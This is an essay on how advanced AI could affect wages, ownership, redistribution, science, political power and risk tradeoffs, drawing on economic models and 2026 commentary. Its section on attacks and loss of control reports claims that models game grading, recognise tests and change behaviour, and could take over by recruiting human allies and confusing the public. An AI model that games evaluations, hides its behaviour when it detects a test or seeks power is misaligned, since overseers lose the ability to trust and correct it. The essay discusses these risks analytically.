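Events have changed some forecasters' minds more than arguments have. Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In a November 2026 essay, "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", Patel predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

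That was evidence about capability, and no event has yet tested beliefs about AI's economic effects as clearly. A better test would come if agents took over most of the work in an industry. Economists would have reason to raise their forecasts if the industry's output per worker rose several times over and its customers kept buying more, while AI experts would have reason to lower theirs if output hardly changed because the remaining human tasks held it back.

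## What would happen to wages and ownership?

If agents took over most of an industry's work, its output could rise several times over while its workers' pay fell. When machines take over a task, the people who did it have to compete for other work, which pushes pay down. But cheaper and more plentiful machine output raises demand for the tasks that still need people, which pushes pay up. If timber and bricks cost half as much, for example, more families can afford to hire a builder.

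Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put both forces into one formula. Suppose there are K machines for each worker, a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines can do a share m of all tasks, output per worker (Y) and pay are

1/Y = m²/K + (1 − m)²

pay = ((1 − m) × Y)²

This holds while workers are scarcer than machines. Once they aren't, a worker is worth the same as one machine, so pay is 1 and output is K + 1.

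| Tasks machines can do | Output (10 machines per worker) | Pay (10 machines) | Labour share (10 machines) | Pay (20 machines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 3.6 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 6.9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 9% | 1 |

With ten machines per worker, pay rises until machines can do about 70% of tasks, then falls by more than three quarters. By the time machines can do 90%, all the workers share the last tenth of the tasks, so their work is no longer scarce. Output keeps rising, but the machine owners' income rises by more than output does because workers' pay falls.

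Investment can delay the fall in wages. When 90% of tasks are automated, doubling the number of machines more than triples wages, because the remaining human tasks become scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. Once all tasks are automated, extra machines have no effect on wages.

They simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Pay |
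|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Keeps rising, as output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, but some always need people | Collapses, then starts to recover in about year 9 |

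With the starting values used, pay falls to a little over a third of its initial level. The burst scenario shows that pay can collapse even if machines never learn to do everything, because automation advances faster than investment for a few years.

Two extensions of the model change these results in opposite directions. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives a tenth of income, it limits investment, and pay peaks after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, better technology makes everyone more productive, and pay can start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so we can't tell from the model which effect would be stronger.

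### Pay when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who also advises Anthropic, works out where pay would settle in the long run. His main assumptions are that enough computing power can do any job, with robots for the physical part, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive, so everyone earns what their work adds to output.

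In this economy, a worker's pay depends on how much computing power the worker saves. If the computing needed to do a nurse's job cost $40,000 a year, no hospital would pay a nurse more than that. People might still do some work, such as crafts or hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it and computers are more useful elsewhere. But they would earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

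Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, but in Restrepo's model its price stops falling, because every additional chip can do useful work and its rent settles at the value of that work. Pay then stays roughly constant instead of falling with the price of computing. Output grows with the supply of chips, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

Labour's share of income could take years to fall close to zero. Even with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could replace only about 10 million of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, it could do as much work as the whole workforce after about seven years, and labour's share could then be at most a half. The share would take another five and a half years to fall to 1%.

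Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so nobody could hire them for less. This argument works only if people and computing power are the only scarce resources. In a real zone, workers would also need land, energy and machinery, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Korinek and Suh get a different answer because workers in their model already depend on machines at the start, and the cost of renting a machine roughly triples once it can work without people.

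Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the losses. Still, it is much safer to predict that labour's share of income will fall than that pay won't fall. Even if total pay doesn't fall, individual workers can lose a lot. Pay adjusts gradually when chips limit automation, but when software is the limit, a breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once.

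### Would people still pay for a person?

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. Alex Imas disagrees in *What will be scarce?*, and expects spending and jobs to move to a "relational sector", where customers buy something partly because a person provides it. Live music, care and personal service are obvious candidates. Human attention should become relatively expensive, because machines can make everything else plentiful but can't increase the number of people.

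Even a mild preference for human-provided goods could lead people to spend most of their money on human work. Trammell gives an example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A consumer's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-provided ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-provided ones up to 1, but each additional machine-made good adds less than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds, human work receives 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

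Evidence on what people buy is mixed. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same good after learning that others would be prevented from buying it. In a follow-up by Imas and Graelin Mandel, the premium was much smaller when AI had helped make the product, because people thought AI could easily make more. Both experiments tested exclusivity, which is only one reason to want a human provider.

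*Creative destruction* (2026) tested the preference for human work more directly, by selling games designed by people or by AI. Buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI games when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they knew no human was involved. The difference between the two premiums could easily be due to chance. But a game is a finished product, and buyers may care more about whether a human provides a service such as elder care.

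For services, whether people prefer a human or a robot depends on the occasion. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of deliveries, cites research in which customers of luxury services were less keen on robots than other customers. But people preferred a robot when buying something embarrassing, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, because they felt less judged.

Trammell thinks the preference for work done by people will slow the decline in labour's share but not reverse it. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and the sector's wages are less than 0.6% of GDP. Those wages would have to grow about a hundredfold relative to the economy to keep labour's share near 60% on their own. Care and teaching are much larger, but families buy them partly for results that a machine might deliver better.

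The formula also assumes that people tire of what machines make, but companies keep inventing new products. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now, although nobody else can make it, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. People also have limited time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, some people might not go to a concert even if it were free.

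People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch far stronger programs, which suggests that some demand for human work would remain even if machines did it better. But chess employs very few people, and a few stars could earn most of the money in other work that customers prefer a human to do. Demand for this work would also depend on who owns the machines. One billionaire can attend only so many concerts, so human services would employ far more people if income from capital were widely spread.

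### Who would own the gains?

Ownership of capital isn't widely spread at the moment. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) compares US distributions using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Homes, which don't help produce chips or robots, make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population.

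Workers' share of US income had reached a record low by September 2026, according to *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026).

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right once machines can replace workers. Tools have needed workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

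Small differences in returns and saving would then compound. Suppose one family earns 20% a year on its wealth and reinvests nine tenths of the return, so its fortune grows by 18% a year. Another earns 15% and reinvests six tenths, so its fortune grows by 9%. If they start equal, the first is about 11 times as rich after 30 years. Large investors can also invest in private companies that most savers can't, and those companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In the past, new entrepreneurs often overtook the owners of old fortunes, but this would stop if AI founded the companies and existing owners held the AI.

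Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share would fall to zero only in extreme cases, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there is. The second condition is harder to meet because AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If it loses 30% of its value a year and savers also want a 3% return, every $100 of machines has to earn $33 a year indefinitely.

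That condition is demanding but possible to meet. Binder estimates that $100 of machines and buildings would produce $70 of goods a year, which would easily meet it. Albrecht also accepts that capital's share of income could rise to about 70% before levelling off. Who owns capital would matter enormously at that level too, so the dispute over whether labour's share would fall to zero matters less than it seems.

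*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* points out that labour's share of income has survived 200 years of new technology. Each of those technologies left people with plenty to do, so this history is good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about machines that can do everything.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different kind of objection. He says Trammell and Patel take for granted that people will remain the main owners of capital, keep control of investment decisions made by systems smarter than they are, and have their property rights respected on any scale. If any of these assumptions fails, a family's savings may not protect it at all.

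### Countries that own little AI

Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because imported machines and methods can make their many workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this source of growth would disappear if machines could run without workers. Income per person would then depend mainly on capital per person, so a country with a twentieth as much capital per person would have roughly a twentieth of the income.

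Countries that sell labour abroad, through call centres or migrants who send money home, would be especially exposed. Restrepo's ceiling on pay would apply to their workers too. If AI could answer calls for $3,000 a year per worker replaced, nobody in Manila could earn more than that for answering them. Low pay would delay automation, since employers would gain more by replacing a $50,000 worker than a $5,000 one, but it would also leave less room for pay to rise.

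Oil and minerals offer poor countries only limited protection, because natural resources earn only a small share of world income and foreigners own much of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. People in poor countries would still gain as consumers, for instance by getting cheap medical advice, but their governments would find it hard to tax companies whose owners and computers are abroad.

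### How large would the transfers have to be?

Tabarrok's calculation in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) gives surprisingly small numbers. It asks how much money would keep workers' total income after ten years at the level it would have reached without AI, assuming growth of 2% a year and a labour share of 60% in that case. The transfer, as a share of GDP, is

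60% ÷ (GDP with AI ÷ GDP without AI) − labour share with AI

| View of AI | Growth per year | Labour share after 10 years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pessimist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Economic optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Technological optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the last case, the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, so workers could keep the same income with only 28% of it.

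The result depends on growth and job losses happening at the same time. If labour's share fell to 22.9% but growth reached only 4% a year, the transfer would be more than a quarter of GDP. Tabarrok acknowledges that redistribution would be very difficult if labour's share collapsed while growth stayed ordinary. In Korinek and Suh's model, a burst of automation could leave workers worse off before investment caught up.

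Total figures also don't show which workers lose. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, compensating cognitive workers would cost about 9% of GDP. Tabarrok replies that governments could provide part of this compensation by taxing consumption instead of work. If workers receive 45% of income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from wages to consumption saves them 55 cents. A shift of 5% of GDP would therefore save them 2.75% of GDP. The saving would probably be smaller in the first years, because workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do.

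Governments have paid out such sums before. US unemployment benefits temporarily reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain made a one-time payment of roughly 5% of GDP to slave owners when it abolished slavery. But workers whose jobs never came back would need support indefinitely.

A transfer that met Tabarrok's target would protect workers' income, but it would not address the ownership problem, because owners would still receive most of the economy's growth and could reinvest it.

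### Comparing the remedies

The costs below are rough estimates for the United States today, assuming 5 million workers lose their jobs, retraining costs $20,000 per worker, and wage insurance pays half of a $30,000 pay cut.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Moves people into work machines can't do | $100 billion once (0.3% of GDP) | Useless if no such work remains |
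| Wage insurance | Replaces part of a lost wage for a few years | $75 billion a year (0.2%) | Requires a new job |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Pays everyone, working or not | $4.1 trillion a year (13%) | Expensive unless output grows a lot |
| $50,000 grant to each newborn | Gives people capital that grows with the economy | $180 billion a year (0.6%) | Does nothing for today's workers |

Retraining and wage insurance suit partial automation, when some occupations shrink while pay in others rises. They cost little, but retraining adds workers to the remaining human jobs, which holds down pay there. Basic income works at any level of automation, and if the economy doubled in size, the same payment would take half as large a share of it. Capital grants are the only remedy in the table that changes who owns the machines, provided recipients don't sell early.

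Governments would also have to fund a basic income, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that taxes on wages may bring in less just when governments need more. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, replies that labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before revenue dropped below its present level. That is reassuring about existing budgets, but it doesn't cover the added cost of a basic income.

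A tax on computing power would raise too little at present. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, notes that even taking all of a projected $1.4 trillion in annual AI spending wouldn't cover the US federal deficit. A 10% tax would raise at most $140 billion, or about $400 per American, and would push some data centres abroad. If Restrepo is right that most of national income will eventually go to computing, the same tax would then raise a great deal. Restrepo suggests that governments could also treat computing power as a public resource and share out its returns.

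Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They admit that it would slow growth and that countries would have to act together, because investors can put new factories wherever taxes are low. When capital grows by 5% a year, those choices change where it is located only slowly, but if capital doubled every year, a low-tax country could pull far ahead within a year or two.

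Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying the tax. Savers who earn less invest less, and with fewer machines, workers produce and earn less. International agreement wouldn't prevent this, since people in any country could still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it.

Korinek and Suh's formula suggests that both sides can be right, at different times. Losing a fifth of the machines cuts pay by about 30% when 90% of tasks are automated and there are 20 machines per worker, but it doesn't change pay when every task is automated. A heavy capital tax would therefore harm workers most during the transition, and be much safer once their pay no longer depended on the number of machines. By then, though, ownership might already be highly concentrated.

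A flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, avoids much of this problem because it doesn't penalise saving. Trammell and Patel accept that it would be efficient in a fully automated economy where large investors have no advantage over small ones. The payments would give everyone an income, but the biggest savers would still gradually come to own nearly everything.

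## What could change beyond the economy?

Even if payments replaced lost wages, AI could change who runs a country, how people spend their days and how soon medicine improves. These effects could matter more than income, though they are harder to measure.

### Science and health

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar claim about technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress would probably take less than ten years.

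Making a century's discoveries in a decade would, by a rough calculation, take 10 times today's research effort at the start and 500 times at the end. This assumes that effort would otherwise have grown 4% a year, or 50-fold over the century. It also assumes that twice the effort brings discoveries twice as fast, so going ten times faster takes ten times the effort at every stage. At its recent pace, the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 500-fold in about seven and a half years. If the chips of early 2026 could match all human researchers, the supply of thinking could therefore grow fast enough, unless researchers duplicate much of each other's work. If duplication meant that doubling the pace took four times the effort, the final requirement would be 5,000 times today's level.

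But thinking is only part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields like mathematics, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Results from 2026 fit this pattern. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, according to their "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

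Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. In October, CNN's "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy" reported that a Copenhagen team had already made essentially the same finding and that the system's function was still unknown. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, which is slower than searching a database.

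Human trials are slower still. Suppose a trial needs 300 heart attacks among its participants to show whether a drug prevents them, and 1% of participants have one each year. The trial would take three years with 10,000 participants and one year with 30,000. But if the drug's worst side effect appears after five years, extra participants won't reveal it sooner. AI could still help a great deal by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If half did, the same number of trials would produce about five times as many medicines.

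Longer lives would be the greatest benefit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that such a gain would have a precedent, because life expectancy rose enormously in the last century. That rise shows how much medicine can achieve, but most of it came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, so it doesn't show that anyone can slow ageing.

### Would citizens keep their influence?

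*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. On this argument, AI could remove much of that need, and competition would push even reluctant states and companies to use it.

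The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to win back a share of that wealth. People might stay rich but lose their influence, or eventually be unable to compete with AI companies for land and energy.

The main historical evidence, which is disputed, comes from states that live on oil revenue and supposedly can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the weakening of democracy. But Andersen and Ross note that many other studies had found that authoritarian countries with more oil were less likely to become democratic. The answer seems to depend partly on statistical choices,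 such as how to treat missing data. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't infer from them what would happen if a state needed neither.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems don't own property, all the income they produce goes to human owners. Those owners could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and the owners would be few enough to agree on a response. On this view, if AI does what its owners want, a small elite holding power is about ten times as likely as no human holding power.

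David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied in an interview with Wiblin that owners can lose power too. His example was the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This shows that ownership doesn't protect people permanently. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, not to machines, so the example is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that all humans would lose power.

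Automated police and weapons would remove a check on rule by a small elite. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that elites would have less reason to pay for public schools or a basic income once they no longer needed educated workers. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic, and recommends strong competition policy to prevent a few companies from controlling most AI.

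Citizens might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual decline for including only feedback that makes the decline worse. Workers can organise and voters can elect governments that restrict AI, just as workers and voters pushed back against industrialisation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also presents politics as the remedy for many kinds of disempowerment.

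That reply is convincing for the early stages, when strikes still cost employers money and the police are still human. It is weaker for later stages, because people who lost influence would also lose the means to resist that loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that relying on machines counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way to regain control.

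### Attacks and loss of control

The weak links that slow AI's benefits can help an attacker, who may need to damage only one. Jones gives the example of someone using a superhuman programming agent to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones says in slides from February 2026 that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Suppose one person in ten million would try to release a deadly virus in a given year. If 10,000 people know how to make one, the world can expect an attempt about once in a thousand years. If AI gives 100 million people that ability, the world can expect ten attempts a year.

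But weak links also hold back attackers. Someone with a perfect design for a virus still has to obtain materials, grow it and spread it. Controls on any of those steps could prevent an attack, even if AI could still provide the design.

People could also lose control of AI without anyone misusing it. Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned of this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

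Christiano's reason, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. For both figures to hold, the risk would have to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years.

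He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He thinks no single current method has more than a 50% chance of controlling it.

The warning depends on AI becoming far more capable than people, having goals its developers didn't intend, and gaining enough power that nobody can stop it. Evidence for the first two is growing, since progress is fast and models already cheat on tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's further point that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, which makes good results less reassuring.

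The last step is much less certain. AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, and today's robots couldn't replace those people. Christiano answers that an AI could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether a crisis was the fault of AI, the government or a technology company. That makes a takeover without robots conceivable but doesn't show that one is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect slow adoption to leave time for ordinary safeguards. The superforecasters in METR's pilot study also gave extreme events very low odds.

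In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales identifies another gap in many arguments about takeover. Even if AI could gain vast power, it might not use it to disempower people.

Christiano's estimates are higher than most researchers'. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His expertise is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but nobody has forecast such events well enough to justify a precise number.

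### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats this as a problem in economics. In one case, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because official estimates imply about $250,000 for a year of life and consumption is about $40,000. The cost of the risk is therefore 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% gain. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10 times consumption.

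When that happens depends on how much people value extra money. Let c be consumption relative to today.

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when c is about 55, after 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society would accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.
- If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, a common assumption in economics, the value might be 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after 4.5 years and a total risk of about 4%.

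If the yearly risk were 2%, its cost would be 12% from the start, and under either assumption society should not use the AI at all. Christiano's 10% risk for the next year would imply a cost of 60%, although the takeover he describes might leave people alive.

Better health raises the risk worth accepting more than faster growth does. In a second version of his model, with a single risk at the start and a ceiling on wellbeing, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because the extra years of life offset the years that people might lose. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine, where clinical trials make quick progress hardest. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

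The same reasoning can support heavy spending on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade could be worthwhile, even without counting benefits to future generations. This assumes spending could remove up to half of a 1% risk. If it reduced the risk very little, the right amount could be zero. The slides suggest a more modest $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of US GDP.

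### What would people do without work?

Work gives many people company, status and purpose as well as pay. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*, with support from Google DeepMind. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money, a third for the work itself, 23% for the company of others and 17% for status. These shares were similar across income groups and for manual and office workers.

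Most people would leave their job if they could keep their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of that salary. People who worked mainly for money would mostly turn to leisure or travel, while most of those who valued the work itself would volunteer or care for others.

These are answers to a hypothetical question, and choosing to leave a job is different from losing it. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh, where some people received paid work and others received the same money without work. Work improved wellbeing much more than money alone, and about two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. But people in a camp have few other ways to fill their days, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

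Lottery winners offer a more hopeful comparison. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist et al., 2020) found that large prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade, so unearned income in itself doesn't seem to make people miserable. But winners can keep their jobs, and they live in a society where work still brings respect. Nobody has studied a country where almost everyone's work has lost its economic value.

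People might find new sources of purpose to replace work. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) suggests that they could spend more time governing themselves, since a shortage of free time has always limited democracy, but that this depends on the institutions around them. Discontent could also become political. In Jacobs's survey, workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more inclined to believe that the political system is rigged, and this link was stronger among those who valued work for more than pay. A basic income might therefore fail to prevent a backlash even if it prevented poverty.

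### Institutions built for slow change

Governments would have to deal with all this on timetables designed for slow growth. The table shows how much an economy would change during a four-year term, and how far a benefit that rises only with prices would fall behind average income in five years.

| Growth per year | Growth over a four-year term | Benefit's fall relative to income after five years |
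|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 9% |
| 15% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 186% | 73% |

Automatic adjustments could solve the benefit problem, but many decisions need people to think and negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. If technology sped up tenfold but people didn't, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

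Rules can cause delays even in an emergency. A key US meeting on approving the Pfizer vaccine for COVID-19 took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' notice. AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but a legislature would still have to change the rule.

Unrest might also begin before the technology arrives, if enough people expect AI to take their jobs or their vote. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. The unrest might slow AI down, a possibility most forecasts of rapid change leave out.

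Governments' proposals in 2026 dealt mainly with the safety of AI systems. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of incidents. The prime minister's office announced in "We need to draw a line in the sand" that Britain would pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

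A year is fast for an international agreement, but at METR's latest doubling time, the software horizon would grow tenfold over that year. Safety rules would also do little for citizens whose work the state no longer needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting earlier on that problem, for instance by spreading data centres across democratic countries and agreeing to share power before anyone knows who will come out ahead, when such agreements are easier to reach.
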